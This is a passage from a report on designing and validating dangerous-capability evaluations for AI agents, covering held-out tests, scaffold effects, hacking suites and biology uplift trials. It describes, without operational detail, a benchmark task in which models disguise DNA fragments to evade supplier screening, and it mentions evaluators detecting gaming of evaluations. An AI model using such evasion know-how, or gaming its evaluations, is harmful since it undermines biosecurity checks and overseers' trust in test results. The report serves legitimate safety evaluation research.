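The team keeps tuning until it has dealt with every spurious failure and every other major kind of failure. If new causes of failure keep appearing, it can stop after dealing with the five most important ones. The team then runs the test set. When it finds a spurious failure there, it can fix the problem and rerun the task, fix it and let the agent continue from that point, or count the run as a success. It can do the same for any other kind of failure that it decided during development to patch.

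How the team sorts failures can change the result a great deal. Suppose a model passes 8 of 20 test tasks, and 3 of its failures are spurious, 4 are tradeoffs and 5 are real. The raw score is 40%. It rises to 55% if the team counts the spurious failures as successes, and to 75% if it counts the tradeoffs as well. If the threshold is 50%, whether the model reaches it depends on whether those three failures really are spurious.

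METR asks for a written explanation of every failed run, which a third party can check against the transcripts. An attentive person with no special expertise should be able to recognise a spurious failure caused by the model's habits. These failures should also recur and mostly err in the same direction. For example, a model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a bad habit, while one that errs in both directions probably has poor judgement.

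The guidelines also treat a development score well above the test score as a sign of overfitting, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two sets. The team should then try a less tuned version of the agent on the test set. If that version does better, the tuning has done harm. Comparing the two scores is a weak check for small suites. With 20 tasks in each set, ten runs per task and the variances assumed earlier, the gap has to exceed about 20 percentage points before chance is unlikely to explain it.

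Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and successes on very hard ones may mean an agent can pass by guessing. If the score falls after evaluators exclude or rerun some attempts, METR treats that as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

METR designed its rules to favour higher scores. Evaluators must repair spurious failures, but they can alter and rerun a passed task only if they find a clear bug or new human attempts show that the task is much easier than it seemed. This makes it harder for a developer to explain away alarming results, but it risks overstating what the model can do. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

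Reading the test transcripts also makes the test set less reliable for evaluating the next model, since any change the team then makes may reflect those tasks. *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (2022) describes an agent that beat the leading models in one set of unfamiliar environments but did worse than them in another. Its developers' design choices had probably come to fit the first set. The paper suggests that this is common but rarely published, because researchers keep modifying an agent until its test result looks good.

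### Why METR measured its own tuning on new tasks

METR wanted to estimate how much capability other people could add to a model after an evaluation, so that a developer could include a safety margin. It had spent about a year improving its agents using existing tasks. Measuring the improvement on those same tasks would have combined general gains with fixes that helped only on them. Other people will tune for other purposes, so only the general gains help predict what they could achieve.

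METR (2024) therefore assembled 195 tasks that it had not used to develop or train its agents. With a simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of them. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, succeeded on 30%. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, an increase that could be due to chance.

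These figures suggest that extra tuning adds little once a developer has trained a model well as an agent, but they could be wrong in either direction. METR had included some groups of tasks only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had some success on them, which may exaggerate the differences between agents. But METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public interface, and full access might have produced larger gains.

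The estimate is especially weak for hacking. Only two of the 195 tasks were about cybersecurity, and they carried 2% of the weight, compared with about 60% for question answering and reasoning. A developer that used the 8-point gain as its safety margin for network intrusion would be assuming that tuning helps with intrusion about as much as with answering questions.

### Matching the held-out tasks to the claim

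New tasks protect against overfitting only if they differ enough from the ones the team tuned on. *AI Agents That Matter* argues that the more general the ability an agent is meant to have, the more the held-out material should differ from the development material. In it, Kapoor and colleagues sorted 17 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality and checked whether each held out the kind of material appropriate to its level.

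| Level of generality | Example of the claim | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distribution | Solves US grade-school maths problems | More problems of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task | Books flights, even after the website changes | Changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| One domain | Does any task on the web | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Several domains | Browses the web and controls robots | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

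Only 5 of the 17 benchmarks had suitable held-out material, even counting those whose designers had merely said they would add some. Seven had none and no stated plans to add any. Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess which level the designers had in mind, so users of those benchmarks have to guess too.

In the insider example, holding out a few tasks on the replica network supports a claim about that network only. A claim about moving through the operators' networks in general requires holding out whole networks, with different layouts and detection products. A claim about cyberattacks in general requires holding out whole kinds of attack. For example, a team that tuned its scaffold on memory corruption could test it on web applications.

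A team that holds out two of its four replica networks has only two left for tuning. If the model fails on both held-out networks, the 95% upper bound on its success rate across all networks is still 78%. A small team may be better off making a narrower claim that it can support.

CORE-Bench's designers partly followed their own advice by keeping a private set of other papers, which they planned to use once an agent passed 80% on the original set. Testing an agent on these papers can show whether its success carries over to new papers of the same kind. The papers themselves are public, however, so a model may have seen them in training.

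More recently, the group has also tested agents on single, long tasks in the real world. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple app and get it into Apple's App Store. They fixed problems with the setup in two dry runs, which ended before anything was submitted to Apple. Apple accepted the app from the main run, in which people intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash, and one was needed because the agent couldn't find login details it already had.

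The researchers prepared on the same task they measured, so this evaluation had no separate test task. The result still supports the claim that an agent can publish an app with this much help, because the app is in the store. But a single success is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed or how it would handle another company's procedures. Kapoor and colleagues accept this limit and recommend recording when, why and how people step in.

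### The risk of tuning too little

An evaluator can avoid overfitting by barely tuning, but may then badly underestimate the model. Kapoor's group used its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, for every model on CORE-Bench to compare them fairly. The results changed when the group switched to Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent.

| Model | Score with CORE-Agent | Score with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
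| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 looked weaker than the older Opus 4.1 with CORE-Agent but far stronger with Claude Code, and correcting the grading errors raised its Claude Code score to 95%. The group doesn't know why the two agents gave such different results. CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered a stronger one, or Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well with Claude Code. Either way, a safety team that relied on CORE-Agent would have missed an ability available to any customer using a commercial product.

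Differences between scaffolds are often much smaller. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared several scaffolds on two models and found that success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points. But the number of tokens (chunks of text) used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, so a model with a wasteful scaffold could score low if the token budget is tight.

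METR mostly uses two general scaffolds that it hasn't specifically optimised for any company's models. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Nikola Jurkovic compared them with the companies' own products. When he repeatedly resampled the results, Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 had a longer one with Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

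This work keeps parts of the 2024 procedure. Jurkovic read transcripts where the commercial scaffolds did unusually badly and re-scored runs where the scoring code had rejected correct answers over stray spaces or line breaks. He also quadrupled the token budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code, which barely changed its horizon. But he doesn't describe separate development and test sets, and METR now also relies on developers for information about elicitation. When it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR took into account what OpenAI told it about elicitation and expected capabilities, information that an outside evaluator can't easily check.

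UK AISI puts more emphasis on the danger of underestimating models. Its *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* says that identifying dangerous capabilities requires testing models at the upper limit of their abilities. In mid-2026, the institute reported that raising the usual caps on computing power changed both agents' measured capability and the apparent speed of progress. It also reads more transcripts. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, it explains that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would let a model solve more tasks. Guidance for outside evaluators from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, also includes elicitation experiments as a step in running an evaluation.

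Separate development and test sets avoid both errors in principle, but in a small suite each network the team uses for tuning leaves one fewer for testing.

Attackers don't have to make this compromise, and some benefit from overfitting. The insider only needs to get through his employer's network. If he can build a copy of it, or make many attempts unnoticed, he can adapt his scaffold to that network as closely as the developers of the password checker did. Suppose the team's agent succeeds in 70% of attempts on the networks it was tuned on and 40% on held-out ones. The 40% figure is an estimate of how often an attacker would succeed on an unfamiliar network. For an insider who can rehearse, the better estimate is closer to 70%, though 70% may be too high if the agent exploits quirks of the replicas that real networks don't have.

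## Do several reference cases reduce the overfitting, and how should they be chosen?

A team that designs a suite around one reference case can't tell which features of that case are part of the capability and which are specific to the case. In the earlier suite of ten memory-corruption puzzles, every program came with its source code, so the team had no reason to ask whether an attacker would have it. Adding a case where the attacker can't see the source would force the team to ask, because it could no longer supply source code with every task.

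Suppose a design choice suits a fraction f of all the cases that matter to the decision, including the first one the team built. If the team draws m further cases at random, then

chance that at least one exposes the problem = 1 − f^m

If a design choice suits only half of all cases, testing it on two further cases has a 75% chance of exposing the problem. If it suits 90% of cases, two more have only a 19% chance, and it would take 22 to raise that to 90%. A few extra cases therefore expose the worst misfits but usually miss the milder ones. Designers can improve the odds by choosing cases that differ from one another. But if every case they think of shares the feature that the design choice depends on, adding more of them won't expose the problem.

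### Three cases instead of one

The original puzzle was a small message server, written in C, with a memory-corruption flaw. Suppose the team adds two cases that differ from it in programming language, kind of flaw and attack setting. One is a utility's customer portal, written in PHP, which lets a logged-in customer open another customer's file. The attacker is outside the network and sees only the website. The other is a Python maintenance script that passes an unchecked file name to a system command. The attacker already has an ordinary employee's account on the server and wants administrator privileges.

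| Choice made for the message server | Customer portal | Maintenance script | Revised design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gets the source code | Doesn't fit: an outsider sees only the website | Fits | State for each case what the attacker can see |
| The model may use 40 commands | Doesn't fit: the attack takes hundreds of requests | Fits | Set a budget well above what any case needs |
| Difficulty is the number of memory defences | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Use the time skilled people need |
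| The model works from a command line | Fits | Fits | Keep |
| The model passes if it submits a hidden string | Fits: the string is in another customer's file | Fits: the string is in an administrator's file | Keep |

The original suite missed three hypothetical models that would be useful to an attacker. The revised suite should catch the model that is poor at memory corruption but good at everything else, and the model that needs 400 commands. It would still miss the model that finds flaws but can't finish an attack, because a model passes each of the three cases only by retrieving the hidden string. The team kept that rule because they could plant a string anywhere, although no real target contains one.

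Three cases that differ in everything help expose bad design choices but make results hard to explain. If a model fails on the portal, the team can't tell whether the language, the flaw or the setting caused the failure. Two options for each of these features give eight combinations, and four of them can be chosen so that every pair of options from different features appears exactly once. The team can estimate the effect of each feature from those four cases, as long as the features don't interact. Real software limits the choice, since memory corruption is common in C and rare in PHP or Python.

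### Coverage, overlap, difficulty and scoring

Gekker and colleagues list four properties of a useful suite: coverage, overlap, a deliberate choice of difficulty, and scoring that suits the decision. Coverage means varying whatever could affect future models' performance, such as the kind of flaw, the attack setting and the programming language, because models may improve much faster in some of these areas than in others. *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, from Irregular, the company behind Gekker and colleagues' paper, adds that even the type of service under attack can change a model's success rate.

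Overlap means having enough similar tasks to compare a model's result on one with its results on others. Every task contains assumptions about how a model will approach it, so a capable model may fail one for an irrelevant reason and a weak model may pass one by luck. Suppose each task has a 20% chance of containing an assumption that makes a capable model fail. If a team writes six tasks for six kinds of flaw, there is a 74% chance that the model will wrongly appear unable to handle at least one kind. If the team instead writes two tasks for each of three kinds, and counts a kind as beyond the model only when it fails both, the chance falls to 12%, but three kinds are left untested. The calculation assumes that paired tasks don't share the same bad assumption, so the team should build them separately.

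Using tasks of varying difficulty can give some warning that a model is approaching the danger threshold. If every task requires the threshold level of capability, a model may score zero until shortly before it becomes dangerous, while easier tasks would have shown it getting closer.

The scoring should reflect how an attacker would use the model. Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of attempts on the message server, 75% on the maintenance script and 20% on the portal. The average, 58%, doesn't describe its performance on any of the three. A criminal who can choose among many targets will look for something like the message server, so 80% is the most relevant figure. For a utility that has only a portal to defend, the relevant figure is 20%, which is still twice the 10% threshold in the insider example. More generally, Gekker and colleagues point out that whether a 5% success rate is dangerous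 depends on the threat model.

They also describe a tradeoff between quality and quantity, in which one excellent evaluation rarely supports a meaningful conclusion and many poor ones usually don't either. Adding tasks doesn't remove an error they all share. If a weak model can find a shortcut in a third of the poor tasks, it will score about 33% whether there are 30 tasks or 3,000.

### Leaving one case out

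A team with several cases can check for overfitting by using all but one to design the evaluation. It fixes the format, prompts, limits, scoring and pass mark, records the success rate it expects on the remaining case, and then runs that case without changing anything. It can repeat this, leaving out each case in turn.

The left-out case must not influence the design. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which selects small sets of tasks to stand in for larger benchmarks, repeats the selection each time it leaves out an agent or a scaffold, so the left-out results can't affect which tasks it picks. People can't start over the way a program can, because they remember the cases they have studied. Only the first case a team leaves out is therefore a clean test, unless different people redo the design each time.

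Suppose the team uses the message server and the maintenance script to settle the design, and the model succeeds on them 80% and 75% of the time. The team then expects about 77.5% on the portal but gets 20%, which is 57.5 percentage points lower. With 20 attempts per case, random variation between attempts would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times. The first two cases, with this design, are therefore a poor guide to the third, and reporting "about 78%" for cases of this general kind would have been badly wrong.

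This gap doesn't show that the design is overfitted. Success rates differ between cases anyway, and with the between-task variance of 0.09 assumed earlier, a new case would differ from the average of two others by at least this much about 13% of the time. The portal task may be harder or broken, or the model may really be worse at attacking websites.

Leaving out each case in turn gives misses of 32.5, 25 and −57.5 points. If the design stays the same, these misses are only the spread of the original success rates in another form, because with three cases each miss is always 1.5 times the distance between that case's rate and the overall average. The check adds information only when the team changes the design and runs the left-out case again. If the success rate on the portal rises from 20% to 65% once the model has enough requests, then up to 45 points of the miss came from the command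 limit. The rest may be difficulty or a real weakness. The new design may fit the portal too closely, so 45 is an upper limit and the team now needs a fourth case.

Comparing the model with something the team hasn't tuned helps separate difficulty from overfitting. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, gives agents development cases to work with and then scores them on hidden ones. It warns that harder hidden cases, differences in scoring and random noise can all produce a gap between development and hidden scores. So on a task about concrete buildings, it also measured the gap for the best-known existing designs. The gap for six models was 0.107 larger than for those designs on the benchmark's reward scale (95% interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of this excess was related to building size, which counted for more in the hidden set. For a hacking suite, skilled people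 can provide the comparison. If their success rate also falls from 90% on the first two cases to 45% on the portal, most of the model's 57.5-point drop could be due to difficulty.

An agent can get full marks on every public case and still score much lower on held-out ones. In *CAE-Bench* (2026), agents write software for engineering simulations, and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 52.21 on public cases and 42.00 on held-out ones. On the 22 tasks where it got full marks on every public case, its held-out average was 66.97. Some drop was likely on those tasks because they were selected for their perfect public scores. The held-out cases also covered different physical inputs, so the fact that they were hidden can't explain the whole drop.

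When a case is left out for testing, its close relatives have to be left out too. *GRADE* (2026) trained a method for analysing records of AI agents' work on several collections of records and tested it on another. When only the test collection was left out of training, the method scored 0.590 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. When related collections were also left out, the score fell to 0.343, although the smaller amount of training data may have contributed. Similarly, a team that left out one of the ten memory-corruption puzzles and kept the other nine would probably get a reassuring result that meant very little.

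### A suite built from steps in one attack

Several tasks aren't always several cases of the same capability. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite that OpenAI and Anthropic have used to test their models' biological capabilities. Its three tasks are steps on a possible path to obtaining a hazardous DNA sequence. In Fragment Design, the model divides a sequence into short pieces that a laboratory could order and join. In Screening Evasion, it disguises the pieces so that DNA suppliers' checks don't recognise them. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes a program for a robot that joins DNA pieces.

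The design follows seven principles. Tasks should measure abilities that could help an attacker, while revealing little themselves. They should test models as agents with tools, sample diverse capabilities and correspond to steps on a path to harm. They should also have objective scoring, run automatically in large numbers and come with precisely specified human baselines. For the baselines, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with at least two years of Python experience, gave them up to five hours per task and paid them $200 for each task they finished. The results below are average scores that include partial credit and exclude attempts that a model refused.

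| | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (refused 58%) | refused all | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 (refused 28%) | refused all | 0.73 (refused 10%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Human experts | 0.33 (12 people) | 0.22 (13 people) | 0.20 (9 people) |

Liu and colleagues report that all eight models they tested beat the median expert on all three tasks, though this can apply only where a model gave answers. The scores also show which steps a model would struggle with, which is the main advantage of following a path to harm. Multiplying the scores in a row does not give the chance of completing all three steps, because a score of 0.78 with partial credit is not a 78% chance of success. The suite also leaves out other steps on the path.

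The seven principles do not include building a second, separate case of the same step. Each task has up to ten versions, but they differ only in the prompt or in small details such as the DNA sequence, so the suite has a single reference case for each skill. A second case of laboratory automation might use a different make of robot and a different routine procedure.

A model can also complete all three tasks largely by writing code. Liu and colleagues call this the most important limitation of the suite's coverage, and it affects the human scores too. A biologist would normally design fragments with dedicated software or by hand, and some of the experts' errors were programming errors. The experts also worked from an older prompt with more hints. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence that the models know more biology. Comparing the three tasks could not have revealed the reliance on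 coding, since they all share it.

A laboratory test did check one link between the score and the real world. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a real robot, while a person supplied photographs of the equipment and passed back any error messages. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly, but three successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. The procedure was also routine and used a commercial kit.

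### Variants of the same task

Automatically generated variants take much less work to make than new cases. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) started with 16 Python puzzles and used 24 versions of each, including the original. Its program renames variables, adds misleading comments and inserts code that never runs. It can also pass the result through a tool that encrypts and compresses much of the code. Each puzzle's security flaw stays the same, so the original method of attack still works. The study ran 13 model configurations five times on every version.

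| Version | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Variables renamed | 97.3% |
| All four kinds of added code and comments | 64.0% |
| Renamed, with all four additions | 55.7% |
| Encrypted and compressed | 28.4% |

Renaming barely mattered, so the models were not relying on familiar names. This also makes it less likely that small surface changes explain poor results elsewhere, although the new names were mostly random and not chosen to mislead. The fall to 64.0% is harder to interpret. Running out of the 200,000-token limit caused 97.9% of all failures, although Honarvar and colleagues had set that limit well above what the original puzzles needed. The fall may therefore reflect a limit that suited the original puzzles, like the 40-command limit in the invented suite, as well as any weakness in the models.

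Variants can also expose a lucky pass. *PotARCin* (2026) took 20 abstract reasoning tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed every part of the test, and drew ten new versions of each. The model's average success rate on these was 70%, which shows how far a single pass can overstate reliability. It failed at least one version on 15 of the 20 tasks, but that figure is less informative, since even a model that passes 90% of versions would fail at least one of ten 65% of the time.

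Honarvar and colleagues say that their variants don't test new cybersecurity skills. Twenty-four versions of one puzzle share the same flaw, language and attack setting, so they are far from 24 separate cases. Gekker and colleagues warn that a model may also recognise the original puzzle despite the randomisation. If only the hidden string and the names change, a model that remembers the original solution needs only that recognition to solve the variant. Variants are a good way to test whether success depends on surface details, but the team still has to build new cases to learn about other flaws.

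### Scoring how closely a proxy resembles its target

Designers need to know how similar two tasks are to choose varied cases, and they usually judge this by eye. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose a formula for measuring similarity in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They focus on uplift studies, where people's performance on a safe proxy has to predict how much a model would help them with a harmful target task.

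They describe each task with 18 numbers. Four cover the thinking involved, such as complexity and expertise, six cover fields of knowledge, four cover resources and four cover risk. Let p and t be the lists for the proxy and the target, and let w be a list of weights that reflects how much each feature matters. Their similarity score is

S = Σ(w × p × t) ÷ [Σ(w × p) × Σ(w × t)]

where each sum runs over the 18 features. A second formula converts the score into the chance that the proxy is a valid predictor:

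chance of validity = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₀ − β₁S))

In an example from Vaccaro and colleagues, a harmless protein-making exercise stands in for a plan to acquire dual-use biological materials. They report S = 0.78, which gives an 88% chance of validity when β₀ = 0.75 and β₁ = 1.59. They say that they assumed both parameters for illustration and that researchers would have to estimate them from data. The feature ratings are also hypothetical, so the 88% figure is not evidence about any real proxy.

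The formula also needs work. With the assumed parameters, a proxy with no similarity to its target (S = 0) would still have a 68% chance of being valid. Vaccaro and colleagues don't report the weights behind S = 0.78. Their ratings give S = 1.08 if all 18 features have a weight of 1/18, and 0.06 if all the weights are 1. A similarity score shouldn't change when every weight is multiplied by the same number. The standard cosine measure avoids this problem and gives 0.90 with equal weights.

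The standard for validity is also unclear. The suggested threshold in the main text is that a proxy should explain more than 25% of the variance in results on other tasks, but the threshold in the appendix is a correlation of at least 0.25, which corresponds to only about 6% of the variance. Estimating β₀ and β₁ for harmful target tasks would require the experiments that the proxies are supposed to replace. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest validating proxies on similar but safe tasks first, which is sensible but assumes that the relationship also holds for harmful ones.

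For a suite of several proxies, they suggest using the average similarity over all pairs of proxies and targets, but this average can be the same whether or not the suite covers every target. Suppose there are two targets and two proxies, and each proxy has a similarity of 0.9 to one target and 0.3 to the other. The average is 0.6 whether the proxies resemble different targets or both resemble the same one, although in the second case neither proxy is close to the other target. Scoring each target by its closest proxy and taking the lowest score would distinguish the two suites, giving 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the second.

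Rating the cases on the same list of features is useful even without a reliable formula. A team that does this for its three hacking cases can see which features are the same in all three.

### When the same people choose every case

The main objection to using several cases is that the same designers choose them all. If the team thinks of hacking as finding a planted string, it will plant a string in each case it adds. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) similarly argues that a varied suite of programming benchmarks is a good measure only if the list of skills behind it is clear and correct. If a skill is missing from the list, adding more cases based on the list won't test it. The leave-one-out check won't detect the omission, because the left-out case has the same gap as the rest.

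Benchmarks from different teams can also miss the same capabilities. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) sorted the questions in six well-known benchmarks, including MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, by the capability they test. It found none about evading human oversight, self-replication or AI research, and only 31 about offensive hacking. Nobody designed those benchmarks to detect dangerous capabilities, but the result shows that collecting more tests from different sources won't necessarily fill a gap.

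Testing the same capability in different formats can reduce overfitting. Irregular lists cybersecurity formats including questions and answers, capture-the-flag puzzles, simulated networks, social engineering, building attack tools and evading security products. A network exercise that ends when a server stops working would expose the assumption that every attack ends with finding a hidden string. But changing the format often changes the skill being tested, which can make differences in scores hard to interpret. Formats can also share a bias. The best-practice guide from NAAIMES warns that automatic grading encourages evaluators to measure what a machine can easily score. It recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample, which could reveal, for example, that the grader gives no credit for a nearly complete attack.

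Outside designers are the stronger remedy, provided that they see the threat model and the threshold but not the first case, since people who see an example tend to copy it. Their background also matters. Another group of former puzzle contestants may well produce more puzzles, while someone who investigates real break-ins or runs a water utility's control systems is more likely to notice what the puzzles leave out. A team that has the resources for only three cases could build two itself, as different from each other as the claim allows, and commission the third from outsiders with that kind of experience. If the team doesn't use the third case until it has settled the design, that case tests the team's shared assumptions as well as the features of its own two cases. The outsiders may still share some of those assumptions, and one surprising result won't show which assumption was wrong.

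Keeping cases secret limits contamination, but it also excludes critics who might notice a blind spot. With several cases, the team can publish some for others to criticise and keep the rest secret for measurement. If a model does much better on the published cases, contamination is one possible reason, but the comparison is informative only if the two groups are about equally hard. Independent experts can review the secret cases under a confidentiality agreement.

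The human baselines for the three biology tasks took 175 hours and about $7,000 in payments. A second case for each step would roughly double that, not counting the cost of writing and checking the tasks. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* adds that good suites need continuing maintenance as models and contamination risks change. Variants are a poor substitute for new cases, but they cost little beyond computing time, so a team could use them to check each case and spend most of its budget on cases that differ from one another.

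Publishing several realistic cases can also be more dangerous than publishing one, especially if they follow the steps of an attack and so come closer to a set of instructions. Liu and colleagues published the prompts for two of their tasks but withheld the one for Screening Evasion, so outsiders can't fully examine the task that came closest to deliberate misuse. That task also has the most missing results, because three of the eight models refused every attempt and a fourth refused 90%. A developer can test a version of its own model that doesn't refuse, but an outside team usually needs the developer's help to do this.

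## Do scores on reference tasks predict what models do outside the test?

Adding cases to a suite only compares test results with other test results. Testing whether the scores predict what happens elsewhere requires comparing them with an outcome the designers don't control, such as whether a novice can grow cells in a real laboratory or whether a model gets into a working company's network. The team with the capture-the-flag puzzles would have had to wait six months for an outcome like this. Biology has one large experiment of this kind. Hacking has incidents but no experiment, and AI research and loss of control have very little of either.

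### What the written biology tests suggested

By 2025, models did better than specialists on written questions about laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model correctly answered 43.8% of the specialised troubleshooting questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, while virologists answering questions in their own fields got 22.1%. UK AISI saw a similar pattern on its own private questions. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on open-ended biology questions, and the best models scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61%.

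A model that answers test questions correctly may still be little help to someone who doesn't know what to ask, so researchers have measured what novices can do with models. In one AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI uses language models to grade protocols on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means an essential component is missing. It has had selected protocols tested in a laboratory to check the grades.

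Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports this result as "almost five times more likely", but 4.7 times the odds is close to 4.7 times the likelihood only when success is rare. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the other group had, which is 2.7 times the share. If 50% had, it would mean 82%, or 1.6 times the share.

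Chan and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of eight sets of biosecurity-related computer tasks, in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Older studies with weaker models found much smaller gains. Neither a 100-person OpenAI study of GPT-4 nor an exercise at the research organisation RAND found a statistically significant benefit.

Scores on written tests already seemed to depend on how the questions were posed. *LABBench2* (2026), the successor to a widely used biology benchmark called LAB-Bench, asks for open answers where the original often offered a choice, and some tasks require the model to find a source or work with files. Models' accuracy was 26 to 46% lower than on the matching parts of the original. The new benchmark was also meant to be harder, so the drop reflects added difficulty as well as realism, and the test still involved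 no hands-on lab work.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices with the physical work. Most earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

The team, at the non-profit Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston, most of them undergraduates. Nobody had more than two weeks' practical experience with the main techniques. The team randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first received four hours of training in using models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in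 four-hour sessions. The team told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

Participants had five tasks: measure liquids accurately with a pipette, keep human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assemble two pieces of circular DNA called plasmids (molecular cloning), produce a virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measure a quantity of RNA. The main outcome, which the team registered in advance, was completing the cell culture, cloning and virus tasks. Together, these three tasks model the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

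| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
| A "typical" task, estimated afterwards | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The last row gives an 85.5% probability of any benefit, estimated with a statistical model that pools all five tasks. Hong and colleagues turned to this analysis because few people finished the individual tasks, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had chosen in advance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall result as a positive trend that isn't statistically significant.

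The intermediate steps give more evidence that the models helped. The team divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models than of the internet group reached each step except finishing the cloning task. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who never starts a task misses every step in it. A small advantage in getting started would carry through to most of the later steps.

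### What the forecasters got wrong

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions of the trial's results made before they came out by 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues give the forecasts for the three core tasks as 12.0% with the internet alone and 27.0% with models. These forecasts show what informed people expected at a time when models were already beating virologists on written tests.

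The forecasters expected almost twice as many people in the internet group to succeed as did, an error about the difficulty of the work rather than about AI. They also expected models to multiply the success rate by 2.25. The trial doesn't rule that out, since the interval for the ratio runs up to 2.62, but it does rule out the predicted gain of 15 percentage points. So few people succeeded in either group that the data are compatible with a gain of at most about 7 points.

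If 1,000 novices tried this work, the forecasts implied 150 extra successes because of models, while the trial's results are consistent with about 70 at most. That lower number offers some reassurance to someone estimating how many attackers would succeed this year. Someone who expects the work to become easier, through better kits or videos, needs the gain as a ratio, and the trial provides little evidence about that. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

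### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Manual skill is the obvious explanation for the gap between results on the written tests and in the laboratory. Someone who has read about sterile technique can still contaminate a culture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Another possibility is that the participants used the models badly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work. Benchmark questions, by contrast, come from experts who know the technical terms. However, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. That would be surprising if the main problem were too little use, although the quality of people's questions may matter more than the quantity.

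In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) found a third explanation in the trial's records. Participants in the cloning task first had to work out which DNA pieces to combine and how. This step is purely computational, so a model should be most useful there. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones, but many had requested the right pieces along with others. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to see what people used in their last attempt.

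| Stage of the cloning task | Participants with models |
|---|---|
| In the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right DNA pieces | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Produced both plasmids | 12 |

On the original count, 12 of 56 people (21%) completed the hands-on part, which makes that part look like a severe obstacle. On the new count, 12 of 29 did (41%). Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked however well they carried it out. If all 60 had started with a sound plan and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who planned correctly may also have been more careful workers.

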